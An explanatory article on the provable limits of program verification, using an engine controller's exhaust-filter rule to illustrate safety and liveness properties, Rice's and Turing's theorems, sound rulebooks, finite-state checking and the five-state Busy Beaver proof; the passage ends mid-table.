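# Provable limits on testing and analysing what programs do, and how computer scientists work within them

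## What would it mean to know exactly what a program does?

Program verification is the part of computer science that tries to establish what programs do, and in particular whether they do what people require. The field is nearly as old as the computer, and some of its limits were proved before the first computers were built. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Engineers have nevertheless proved a lot about particular programs, including the guidance software of aircraft and space probes.

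Lawyers took up the subject later, once software had begun to approve loans, grant visas and pick taxpayers for audit. Two articles from 2017 shaped the legal debate: *Trust but Verify*, by Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll, and the longer *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll, Huey and colleagues. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a medical radiation machine that a regulator approved on the basis of its maker's claims. A subtle software bug let the machine deliver unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths.

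### Programs, inputs and properties

A program takes inputs and produces outputs. Its inputs include the data somebody types in and anything else outside the program that can change its behaviour, such as a sensor reading, a file on the disk or the time of day. For example, programs that draw statistical samples have long used the clock to start their random-number generators, so the same program run twice on the same data picks different samples. Its behaviour looks unpredictable only if the clock isn't counted as an input.

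A program's source code describes exactly what the computer will do, but people who read the code often don't know all the consequences of its instructions. Similarly, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

Take the software that controls the engine of a diesel car. Many times a second it reads its inputs: the speed, the temperature, perhaps a request for service data from a mechanic's diagnostic tool. It then sets its outputs, which include whether the exhaust filter is on and whether to send the mechanic an answer. Suppose the law makes two demands of this controller:

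- It must never switch off the exhaust filter while the car is driving.
- It must eventually answer every service request.

(The filter rule is less fanciful than it may look, as Volkswagen's customers discovered in 2015.)

Each demand is a property, meaning a statement about the program's behaviour that is either true or false. Alpern and Schneider (1985) define properties formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, where each state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment. If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A property is then the set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. For the filter rule, the set contains every run in which the filter is never off while the car is driving. Whether the code is under a thousand lines long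 is not a property in this sense, because it concerns the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

A specification is the set of properties that people require of a program, stated precisely enough to check. Verification means establishing that the program has a property on every input, including those nobody has tried.

### "Never" and "eventually"

An observer could see the controller violate one of its two demands but not the other. If an inspector rides in the car with a recorder and, after forty minutes, it shows the filter going off at motorway speed, nothing the controller does afterwards can make that run acceptable. But if the mechanic has sent a service request and has been waiting for forty minutes, or even a year, the controller has not yet broken its obligation, because the answer may still come.

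*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the standard names for two kinds of program property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm, so "the dashboard light never turns green" is also a safety property. The plainer labels "never" and "eventually" avoid this confusion.

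Alpern and Schneider supplied the exact definitions. A property *P* is a "never" property, or safety property, if every run that violates *P* has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. It is an "eventually" property, or liveness property, if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies *P*. The filter rule meets the first definition because any run that breaks it does so at a particular moment, and nothing later can undo the breach. The service rule meets the second because, however many requests are outstanding, the controller could still answer them all and no more might arrive. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) describe the practical difference in terms of refutation: watching a finite part of a run can always expose a violated safety property, but never a violated liveness property.

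This limit applies to observing a program as it runs. Someone who reads the code and finds that the controller discards any request received during a gear change has refuted the service rule without waiting. The asymmetry also doesn't make "never" properties easy to confirm, because after forty minutes on the motorway without a violation, one could still occur in the forty-first.

A sensible specification needs both kinds of property. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, and a car that will not start keeps the filter rule. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a "never" property and an "eventually" property. In the proof, an opening stretch of a run is hopeless if no continuation of it satisfies the property *P*. The "never" half requires that no hopeless stretch occurs. The "eventually" half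 requires that the run either satisfies *P* or contains a hopeless stretch. This is an "eventually" property because any finite stretch can continue in a way that meets the requirement: a hopeless stretch already meets it, and any other stretch has a continuation that satisfies *P*. A run that meets both requirements has no hopeless stretch, so it must satisfy *P*.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. One typically proves a "never" property by showing that a suitable condition holds at the start and that no step of the program can break it. Proving an "eventually" property involves finding a quantity that keeps falling as the program runs but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of requests ahead in the queue.

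Few mechanics would want a promise of an answer with no deadline. If the law instead requires an answer within ten seconds, an inspector with a stopwatch can catch a violation, so the requirement becomes more like a rule that something must never happen. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) attributes this shift to the fact that time keeps advancing, so a deadline must eventually arrive. Someone has to choose that deadline, though, and a controller that answers after eleven seconds now violates the requirement.

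### Ways of finding out

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging what it does. An analyst can also observe the program in ordinary use, but this is weaker because the analyst doesn't choose the inputs. Static analysis means drawing conclusions from the program's text without running it. Kroll and colleagues call both testing and static analysis "testing", but most programmers use the word only for actual runs. The two methods work well together. If an analyst can show from the code that the controller treats all temperatures above five degrees alike, then a single test at twenty degrees covers that whole range, provided the other inputs are held fixed.

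An outsider's options depend on their access to the program. An inspector with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, like someone testing a car's emissions at the exhaust pipe. An inspector with white-box access also sees the code. Kroll and colleagues note that white-box access is stronger because the inspector can still run every black-box test, and can also see which inputs are likely to make a difference.

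The terms need some adjustment for AI models, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the very large collection of numbers that training produces, and little on code that a person wrote. Researchers do not yet use the terms consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to the weights, the architecture and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an output), and classes source code and training data separately as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. It uses "grey-box" only for the access of a company that deploys somebody else's model and so has the logs and prompts but not the weights. The two papers largely agree that an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has black-box access and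 depends on the developer's cooperation for anything deeper.

### Two ways to be wrong

An analyser is a program, or a procedure that people follow, that checks other programs against a rule and passes or flags each one. It can err by passing a program that breaks the rule or by flagging one that obeys it.

| | Analyser passes the controller | Analyser flags the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller obeys the filter rule** | correct | false alarm |
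| **Controller can break the filter rule** | missed fault | correct |

Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* defines a program analysis as sound if it reports every error, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Neither property alone makes an analyser useful, since one that flags every program is sound and one that passes every program is complete.

An analyser between these extremes might check a hundred controllers, five of which can switch off the filter on the road, and flag twenty, including all five. It has missed nothing and raised fifteen false alarms. By Meyer's measure, the share of alarms that are real, its precision is 5/20, or a quarter. Whether that is tolerable depends on who has to look into the twenty. Meyer thinks a missed fault does more damage in principle than a false alarm, but he reports that programmers soon abandon a tool when its useful warnings are hard to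 find among the spurious ones.

Whether an analyser's mistake is a false alarm or a missed fault depends on what counts as a fault. Suppose an analyser reports that a program will run for ever, when in fact it stops. If the program is meant to compute a payroll and finish, the report is a false alarm. If the program is an engine controller, which should keep running as long as the engine does, the same report misses a fault.

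In the legal literature, Desai and Kroll use "complete" for an analysis that catches every fault, which program analysts call "sound". The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which publishes widely used rules for secure coding, also calls a tool complete if it finds all violations, and sound if it gives no false alarms. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise says that sound means "every finding is correct".

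Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, clears up most of this by starting from logic, where a sound system proves only true things. A sound analysis is therefore one whose claims are true. Soundness rules out false alarms if the claim is that a program has a fault, and missed faults if the claim is that it has none. People who want to verify programs care about showing that they have no faults. In their usage, which is the one to keep in mind, a sound analysis never passes a faulty program.

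### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a particular program has a precisely defined property is a yes-or-no question, and often somebody can answer it. Meyer gives the example of two tiny loops, one that repeats until True and one that repeats until False. Anyone can see that the first stops at once and the second never does. He adds that analysers can now determine whether programs stop for very large classes of real software, particularly when programmers supply hints.

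Turing and Rice proved that no method can judge every program correctly. Their theorems concern methods that must handle all programs, and they do not single out any program as unknowable. For one program and one yes-or-no question, a correct method always exists, because either always printing "yes" or always printing "no" will be correct, though we may not know which. Meyer has met people who, on hearing of a tool that checks whether programs stop, object that Turing proved such a tool impossible. He rightly calls the objection incorrect.

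Kroll and colleagues come close to the same mistake. They write that observers can never be certain an existing system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. The theorems they cite do not imply this, and Meyer's two loops are counterexamples to the claim taken literally. It is reasonable enough as a warning about large programs written without verification in mind, and elsewhere in the article they accept that analysis can establish specific facts about restricted classes of programs.

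*Does the specification match what people want?* Theorems about programs don't answer this question. Suppose the law forbids a car's filter to switch off while the car is driving. An engineer might translate "while the car is driving" as "while the speed is above zero" and correctly prove that the controller follows the rule, yet the filter could still switch off at every red light. "Switch off" is also a problem, because a controller could reduce the filter to a twentieth of its effect without switching it off, which probably wouldn't satisfy legislators. The rule also leaves open whether the filter may switch off when it is about to catch fire.

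Statutes often leave such points unsettled, but code has to settle them. Kroll and colleagues observe that the vagueness is frequently deliberate, because it leaves room for later interpretation. They therefore present verification as a way to show that software does what its makers describe, and leave open whether that description satisfies the law. A legislature or a court has to decide whether a car at a red light is "driving" before an engineer has anything to prove.

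## Why can no method judge every program correctly?

Suppose a court rules that a car at a red light is driving, which makes the filter rule exact. A regulator would like a tool that reads any engine controller's code and always correctly reports whether it obeys the rule, but no such tool can exist. The proof starts with the simpler question of whether a program will ever stop.

### The halting theorem

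Computer scientists call a question decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case. Otherwise the question is undecidable. The halting question is whether a given program stops on a given input. Turing's theorem, published in 1936–37, states that this question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and input. The theorem assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory.

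The proof supposes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Call the algorithm D. Given a program P and an input, D always finishes, prints either "stops" or "runs for ever", and is always right. Since a program is a piece of text, it can also serve as an input, even to itself. (Compilers routinely translate their own source code.) So a programmer who had D could write a short program G, which takes the text of a program P and works like this:

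1. Run D to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text.
2. If D prints "stops", go round a loop for ever.
3. If D prints "runs for ever", stop.

When G runs on its own text, D has to predict whether that same run stops. If D prints "stops", G loops for ever, and if D prints "runs for ever", G stops. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that D is never wrong, so D cannot exist.

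The argument applies whether D simulates programs, searches for proofs or uses methods that nobody has thought of yet, as long as D can be run inside G. But the argument does require D to give an answer every time. If D never finishes on the question about G, then G never gets past its first step and runs for ever. D has then given no wrong answer, but anyone who has followed the argument knows that G runs for ever, which D failed to determine.

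Repairing D still leaves some program that it can't judge correctly. A programmer can add a special case so that the new version, D′, gives the right verdict on G, because G still contains the old D. But applying the same construction to D′ produces another program, G′, that D′ can't judge correctly.

Confirming that a program stops is easier than confirming that it runs for ever, since anyone can run it and wait for it to stop. A property is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually prints "yes" for every program that has it and never prints "yes" for a program that lacks it, though it may run for ever on the latter. Stopping is confirmable, but running for ever is not. If both were, running the two confirming algorithms side by side would decide the halting question, because one of them would eventually print "yes". Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*,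 compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but nothing can confirm that it never will.

### Rice's theorem

A regulator may not care whether a controller stops. Rice proved, in work published in 1953, that nearly every other question about behaviour is undecidable too. His theorem covers any property that meets two conditions:

- **It concerns behaviour, not text.** If two programs behave alike on every input, then either both have the property or neither does.
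- **It is non-trivial.** At least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.

For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

In Rice's version, a program's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, if it gives one at all. "Returns the square of its input" and "computes the payroll correctly" meet both conditions. "Contains a loop" is about a program's text, not its behaviour, because a programmer can add a pointless loop without changing any output. A tool can detect loops by reading the code. "Takes fewer than a thousand steps on input 0" isn't about behaviour either, because two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. A tool can check this property by running the program for a thousand steps. "Either stops or doesn't" is trivial because it is true of every program.

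Switching off a filter happens while a controller is running, so the filter rule needs a slightly broader definition of behaviour. Pérez-Acle uses the sequence of visible actions a program performs on each input, ignoring its internal steps and timing. The proof is much the same for both definitions.

Suppose someone has a tool F that always decides correctly whether a controller obeys the filter rule. Take any program M and any input *w*, and write the following controller:

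1. Simulate M running on *w*, leaving the filter on.
2. If the simulation finishes, wait until the car is driving and switch off the filter.

If M runs for ever on *w*, the controller never reaches its second step, so it obeys the rule. If M stops on *w*, the controller can switch off the filter on the road. The controller is therefore faulty exactly when M stops on *w*, so F's verdict on it would show whether M stops. Nobody has to run the controller, because F examines only its text, and a short program could write that text for any M and *w*. Anyone who had F could therefore decide the halting question for every M and *w*, which Turing proved impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

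The controller described so far only simulates M, so it would be useless in a car. But a programmer could hide the same simulation inside a working controller that injects fuel, answers mechanics' queries and advances the simulation by one step in each cycle.

The general proof follows the same plan. Let Z be a program that runs for ever and does nothing visible. Because the property is non-trivial, there is a program Q that has the property if Z lacks it, or lacks it if Z has it. We can then write a program that first simulates M on *w* without any visible action and then behaves like Q. If M runs for ever, this program behaves exactly like Z, and if M stops, it behaves exactly like Q. Since the property depends only on behaviour, a tool that could decide whether any program has it could be used to determine whether M stops.

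### A controller that depends on an open problem

M can be a simple program. In 1742 Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle gives an example that can be adapted to the car. The controller checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and switches off the filter if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Its code is short and any programmer could follow it, but it obeys the filter rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

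The conjecture still appears to be open. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) announces a proof, but *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (2026), from the same month, describes the conjecture as unresolved. *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (2026) uses a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis to show that the number of exceptions up to *N* grows no faster than roughly the square root of *N*. Any exceptions would therefore be very rare, but a single one would switch off the filter.

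Computers have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Pérez-Acle ran his version of the program under step limits from ten to a million, and it passed every time. The runs covered every even number up to about two million. For comparison, he tried a program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

A proof that the controller obeys the filter rule would also prove Goldbach's conjecture. Somebody may yet settle the conjecture, so this doesn't make the controller's behaviour unknowable. But a tool that could judge every controller would have to settle it, along with every other conjecture that a search could refute by finding a counterexample.

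### What can be confirmed

No tool can always decide whether a controller obeys the rule, so a regulator might settle for one that eventually confirms every controller that obeys it, or at least one that eventually flags every controller that breaks it. Whether such a tool can exist depends on the rule.

A tool can eventually confirm any violation of the filter rule, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. It can run the controller for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two, and so on, until it finds an input that makes the controller switch off the filter on the road. No tool can confirm every controller that obeys the rule. Such a tool would confirm the controller built from M and *w* whenever M runs for ever, and no tool can confirm in every such case that M runs for ever. This limit also applies to tools that read the code instead of running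 it, although they can confirm that a great many controllers obey the rule.

The service rule requires the controller to eventually answer every request. No tool can confirm every case in which a controller obeys this rule, or every case in which one breaks it. Pérez-Acle proves this with two constructions, adapted here to the car. The first controller responds to request number *n* by simulating M on *w* for *n* steps. If M has stopped by then, the controller hangs, and otherwise it answers. It obeys the rule exactly when M runs for ever, so no tool can confirm every controller that obeys the rule. The second controller simulates M on *w* to the end before it answers anything. It breaks the rule exactly when M runs for ever, so no tool can confirm every violation either.

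If the controller only has to answer one particular request, a mechanic can confirm that it does by waiting for the answer. Waiting can't confirm that it will answer every request in an endless series, because an answer to one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next.

The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, has the same form as the service rule. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A controller that answers request *n* once the sequence from *n* has reached 1 obeys the service rule if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle suggests that Collatz could also replace Goldbach's conjecture in his example, but it fits less well there. A counterexample to Collatz might be a number whose sequence grows for ever, and a program that follows the sequence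 could never confirm this.

Pérez-Acle also considers secrecy. Suppose the controller stores one secret fact, such as whether the driver has points on their licence, and its service report must read the same either way. Two versions of the report that have agreed so far may differ on the next line, so agreement proves nothing. Violations can also escape confirmation. If one version has ten lines and the other has nine, the tenth may still be on its way. (Pérez-Acle's observer sees the contents of the report but not how long each line took, so slowness by itself does not count as a leak.)

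| Rule | Can a tool confirm every program that obeys it? | Can a tool confirm every program that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch off the filter while driving | No | Yes |
| Eventually answer one particular request | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Keep the report independent of the secret | No | No |

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalisation of Rice's, explains this pattern. It covers confirmable properties of a program's behaviour, again meaning its output for each input. A program has such a property exactly when some finite table of its inputs and outputs guarantees it, so that every program matching the table has the property too. "Returns 7 on input 3" meets this condition, but "never returns 7" doesn't, because any finite table taken from a program that never returns 7 also matches some program that returns 7 on an input outside the table.

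Pérez-Acle proves a corresponding theorem for visible actions. A group of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can list finite records of behaviour such that the programs in the group are exactly those whose behaviour includes at least one of the records. The programs that switch off the filter on the road form a confirmable group, because each record can end when the filter goes off. The programs that obey the filter rule do not, because a controller that obeys the rule throughout a record may still break it afterwards. The programs that obey the service rule do not either, because any finite record covers only finitely many requests.

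He advises people who write rules to require something that the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, if they want evidence to settle whether it complied. The advice is sound but limited, because a signed statement would not satisfy a legislature that wants clean air.

### What every rulebook leaves out

Even if no tool can confirm every compliant program, we can ask how much a good tool has to miss. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who admits a program only if a rulebook covers it. Every program the rulebook covers must have a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a checker can confirm. The checker must always finish. A certificate might be a mathematical proof that the program never switches off the filter. Checking a certificate may be quick even when finding it takes years.

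For any sound rulebook, one that never covers a faulty program, he constructs a compliant program that it omits. Call the program *q*. It works through all possible certificates, one after another, and runs the rulebook's checker on each to see whether it certifies *q* itself. If *q* finds such a certificate, it switches off the filter. (A standard result of computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.)

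If the rulebook certified *q*, then *q* would eventually find the certificate and switch off the filter, so the rulebook would have certified a faulty program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies *q*. The search goes on for ever and the filter stays on, so *q* is a compliant program that the rulebook does not certify.

The program *q* consists of the checker plus a fixed amount of code for the search, so if the checker has *n* bits, *q* has *n* bits plus a constant. For a short rulebook, the constant makes up most of the length. When Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, the search code added 938 to 949 characters. One rulebook passed only programs whose text contained no forbidden operation, and another passed programs that halted within a thousand steps without performing it. None of the four certified its own *q*, and no *q* performed the forbidden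 operation within 100,000 steps.

The gatekeeper could add *q* to the rulebook, but the enlarged rulebook would have a new checker and so would omit another compliant program. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many compliant programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them all would produce a sound rulebook that confirms every compliant program, which is impossible.

The programs a method leaves undecided can be infinite in number and still be a small share of all programs. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple machine language with two registers. His sound methods settled 98.2 per cent of them for the "never" rule. Programs this small are a poor guide to engine software, but the result shows that hard cases need not be common. The risk to a gatekeeper is greater when the people submitting programs know the rulebook and want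 to defeat it.

### Could a person or a stronger AI do it?

Turing's proof applies to AI systems as well as to simple tools, because it puts no limit on D's size, speed or sophistication. An AI system that runs on a computer is a program, however large, so G can contain a copy of it, including its weights. People often suggest that an experienced engineer could also manage what a simple tool cannot, and that suggestion takes longer to answer.

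Random choices don't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised method were right about every program with probability at least two thirds, someone could turn it into one that uses no randomness and is always right. The new method works through the possible sequences of coin flips until those leading to one verdict have a total probability of more than half.

People have long disputed whether the human mind is also an algorithm. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that it is not, because people can see that certain statements are true even when a given formal system cannot prove them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, report a central objection, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

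A regulator mostly does not need to settle the dispute. If inspectors follow a written procedure that determines their verdicts, the procedure is an algorithm and the theorems apply to it. If they rely on insight instead, other people will want evidence, and any fixed standard of evidence that a machine can check amounts to a rulebook. Some compliant programs will still go uncertified, however skilled the person looking for certificates, because no certificate that meets the standard exists for them.

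Panigrahy and Sharan, of Google Research and the University of Southern California, prove a sharper result about AI systems that may decline to answer. They define three terms:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A system is **trusted** by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

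They prove that no system can be all three at once. In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always finishes and uses no randomness. Its task is to report whether a program stops on every input. Let S be a program that runs A on S's own text. If A prints that S stops on every input, S loops forever. If A prints anything else, S stops. An accurate A cannot print that S stops on every input, because S would then loop. So A prints something else, and S stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to prove that S always stops, but A can never report this.

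The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or fail to finish. There the program takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A judging P, rather than running A itself. It first checks that the record is genuine, which always takes finite time. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P stops on every input, the program runs P on that same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the program therefore stops on every input. But A can never give it that verdict, because the program, given itself and the record of that verdict, would have to return an output different from its own.

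The result depends on strict definitions, under which a system that makes one mistake in a billion answers is not accurate and one that fails on a single contrived program does not have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. In one version, they relax the accuracy requirement so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if the system always finishes, it must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

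For properties other than halting, their theorem also assumes that the system always finishes and that running it does not by itself give a program the property in question. For example, if the question is whether programs enter harmful states, the system must not enter such states while it works. Otherwise, every program that used it would enter them too.

The difficulty falls on whoever has to give the verdict, whether a person or a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to show that people reason better than machines, and the proof would not support that claim. The observer succeeds by assuming that A is accurate, and a second AI system could make the same assumption and reach the same conclusion about S. Now suppose Alice is an engineer who never makes a mistake, and a program waits for her verdict on it, loops for ever if she passes it, and stops if she doesn't. Alice cannot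 correctly pass the program, but a colleague who trusts her can see that it will stop.

### All programs and one program

Each of these proofs builds a program to defeat only one particular judge. The way the program is built also reveals the correct answer about it. D′ can be right about G, and anyone who accepts that a rulebook is sound can see that its *q* keeps the filter on.

The theorems also do not rule out a correct tool for a limited range of programs. For any finite collection of controllers, including all those ever sold, the tool could be a list of the right verdicts, although somebody would have to work them out. Some infinite collections are also easy to judge. Pérez-Acle's example is programs that load a number into memory and return it. There is one such program for every number, but a tool can recognise them all from their text and correctly report that none performs a forbidden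 action.

Whether a single program can be proved to obey a rule depends on the axioms used. A checker for proofs from a fixed set of axioms is itself a rulebook. If those axioms are sound, some controller obeys the filter rule but can't be proved from them to do so. Someone who believes the axioms are sound can add that belief as another axiom and then prove that the controller complies. The stronger system will still be unable to prove that some other compliant controller obeys the rule.

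The theorems also assume that the method must judge any program it is given. An engineer who wants a controller approved can choose how to write it, so she can avoid code that is hard to judge, such as a search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

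## Do these theorems apply to real computers, which are finite?

Turing's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. The computer in a car has neither, so strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A memory of *m* bits can hold 2ᵐ different patterns, so a machine with no other storage has at most 2ᵐ states. Suppose first that it receives no input while it runs. Each state then determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same sequence of states for ever. It must run out of new states and return to an earlier one within 2ᵐ steps. If the filter has not gone off on the road within 2ᵐ steps, it never will.

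This method can be extended to programs that take inputs. A sensor has finitely many possible readings, so a checker can list every state that some reading leads to from the starting state, then every state that those lead to, until it finds no new ones. The controller obeys the filter rule if no state on the list has the filter off and the car driving. For the service rule, the checker looks for a cycle of states in which a request is never answered. Even the question about the Goldbach controller becomes decidable, because its counter can reach only the even numbers that fit in memory.

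Turing's argument fails for finite computers because it needs a program that contains the checker used to analyse it. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs using *m* bits of memory must itself use at least about *m* bits. If it used fewer, it would fit inside such a program, which could then do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted. A larger computer can therefore check a smaller one's programs without contradiction.

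### The number of states

The theorems do not strictly apply to finite computers, but checking every possible state is impractical for all but the smallest machines. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A checker that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, a problem engineers call the state explosion.

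However, a program can be easier to analyse than its number of states suggests. For example, a controller might have an eight-byte counter that goes up by one at each step, and switch off the filter when the counter is full. At a billion steps a second, the counter would take about 585 years to fill, which is too long for anyone to discover the problem by running the controller, but anyone who read the code would see it in a minute. So knowing that a machine is finite doesn't tell us whether a clever checker could always find such a shortcut.

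### What a time limit changes

Many systems limit how long a program may run. Ethereum, a network that runs programs submitted by its users, limits the number of computing steps in each transaction. With a limit of *T* steps, the filter rule becomes "never switch off the filter while driving during the first *T* steps". Running a program for *T* steps shows whether it obeys this rule. The same goes for the secrecy rule, and for the service rule if it covers a fixed number of requests.

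Pérez-Acle's budget theorem concerns whether a checker can reach the verdict faster by reading the code. Let D be a checker that is always right about programs with a budget of *T* steps. Somebody can then write a program *d* that works like this:

1. Run D on *d*'s own text, with the budget *T*.
2. If D passes *d*, switch off the filter on the road.
3. If D flags *d*, stop.

If D finishes while *d* still has a few steps left, its verdict is wrong, just as it was for Turing's G. But this time D has a way out, which is to be slow. If D is still working when the budget expires, *d* has kept the filter on throughout, and D can correctly pass it afterwards. An always-correct checker must therefore spend nearly the whole budget on *d*. ("Nearly" hides a constant factor, because running D inside another program takes some extra steps.)

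The text of *d* is the same for every budget except for the number *T*. Raising the budget from a thousand steps to a trillion adds only a few digits to the program, but checking it takes about a billion times as long.

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction, generating the hostile program for each combination of eight checkers and eight budgets, from 8 steps to 1,024. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that went by the program's length. A checker that is always faster than running the program must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

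### What "NP-hard" means for a checker

A program can also be hard to check even when every run is short, because it may have too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a controller reads 300 on-off switches and turns off the filter if their settings meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 250 is on". Each run takes a fraction of a second, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10⁹⁰. Deciding whether any combination meets all the conditions is called the satisfiability problem.

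If somebody supplies a setting that turns off the filter, anyone can check it with a single run. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Another question in NP is whether a school can fit all its classes into its rooms without a clash, since a proposed timetable is easy to check.

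A problem is NP-hard if a computer can quickly translate every question in NP into it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard. Since any list of conditions can go into a controller like the one above, checking programs is NP-hard, even when they contain no loops. Checking fairly simple properties of neural networks is also NP-hard. A checker that was always right and quick would therefore also quickly solve the school's timetable and thousands of other problems for which people have sought quick methods for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such checker exists, but nobody has proved it.

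The budget theorem, by contrast, needs no unproved assumption. It does not rule out that a slow search could produce a certificate that others could check quickly. Pérez-Acle points out that if every verdict under a time limit had such a certificate, NP would contain every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Whether it does is an open question.

"NP-hard" describes a problem as a whole, and many cases of it are easy. For example, if one condition is that switch 4 is on and another is that it is off, the controller is safe whatever the other conditions are.

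### How often do hard cases occur?

Pérez-Acle tried to measure this on random programs. He used a simple machine language with three registers (storage cells that each hold one number). He drew 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden operation.

He needed the right answers to know when the test was wrong. He accepted an answer only if the program stopped, it provably entered a loop, or its text settled the matter, for instance because it didn't contain the forbidden operation.

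About 1.6 per cent of the programs broke the rule. At every program length, half of the violations had occurred by the sixth step. Among faulty programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two faulty programs and a 128-step test missed none.

Longer tests did not help in the same way with secrecy, where a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Even at 4,096 steps, the test wrongly flagged up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs. Each of the 5,434 programs behind that figure published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

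These figures probably understate how common hard cases are, because Pérez-Acle left out the programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine. He also notes that random strings of instructions are not a sample of the software that people write.

### Every machine with five states

A group made up largely of amateurs has done the same exercise without leaving anything out. They studied Turing machines, the simple computers that Turing used in his proof. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its "states" are entries in its table of instructions, not snapshots of memory. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state, so a five-state machine has at most ten instructions.

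In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps an *n*-state machine can run on a tape of zeros if it eventually stops. The maximum is called S(*n*), and the search for it is called the Busy Beaver game. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could decide whether any *n*-state machine stops on such a tape by running it for S(*n*) steps and checking whether it had stopped. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so no algorithm can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, but people can try to work out individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

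In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had established the maximum for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum for five. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is, using the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

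There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine. By ignoring instructions that a machine never reaches and treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as one, the proof reduces these to 181,385,789. It settles them as follows:

| How the proof settles them | Machines |
|---|---|
| A limited run in which the machine stops or enters a recognisable loop | 175,373,810 |
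| Two further automatic methods | 6,011,719 |
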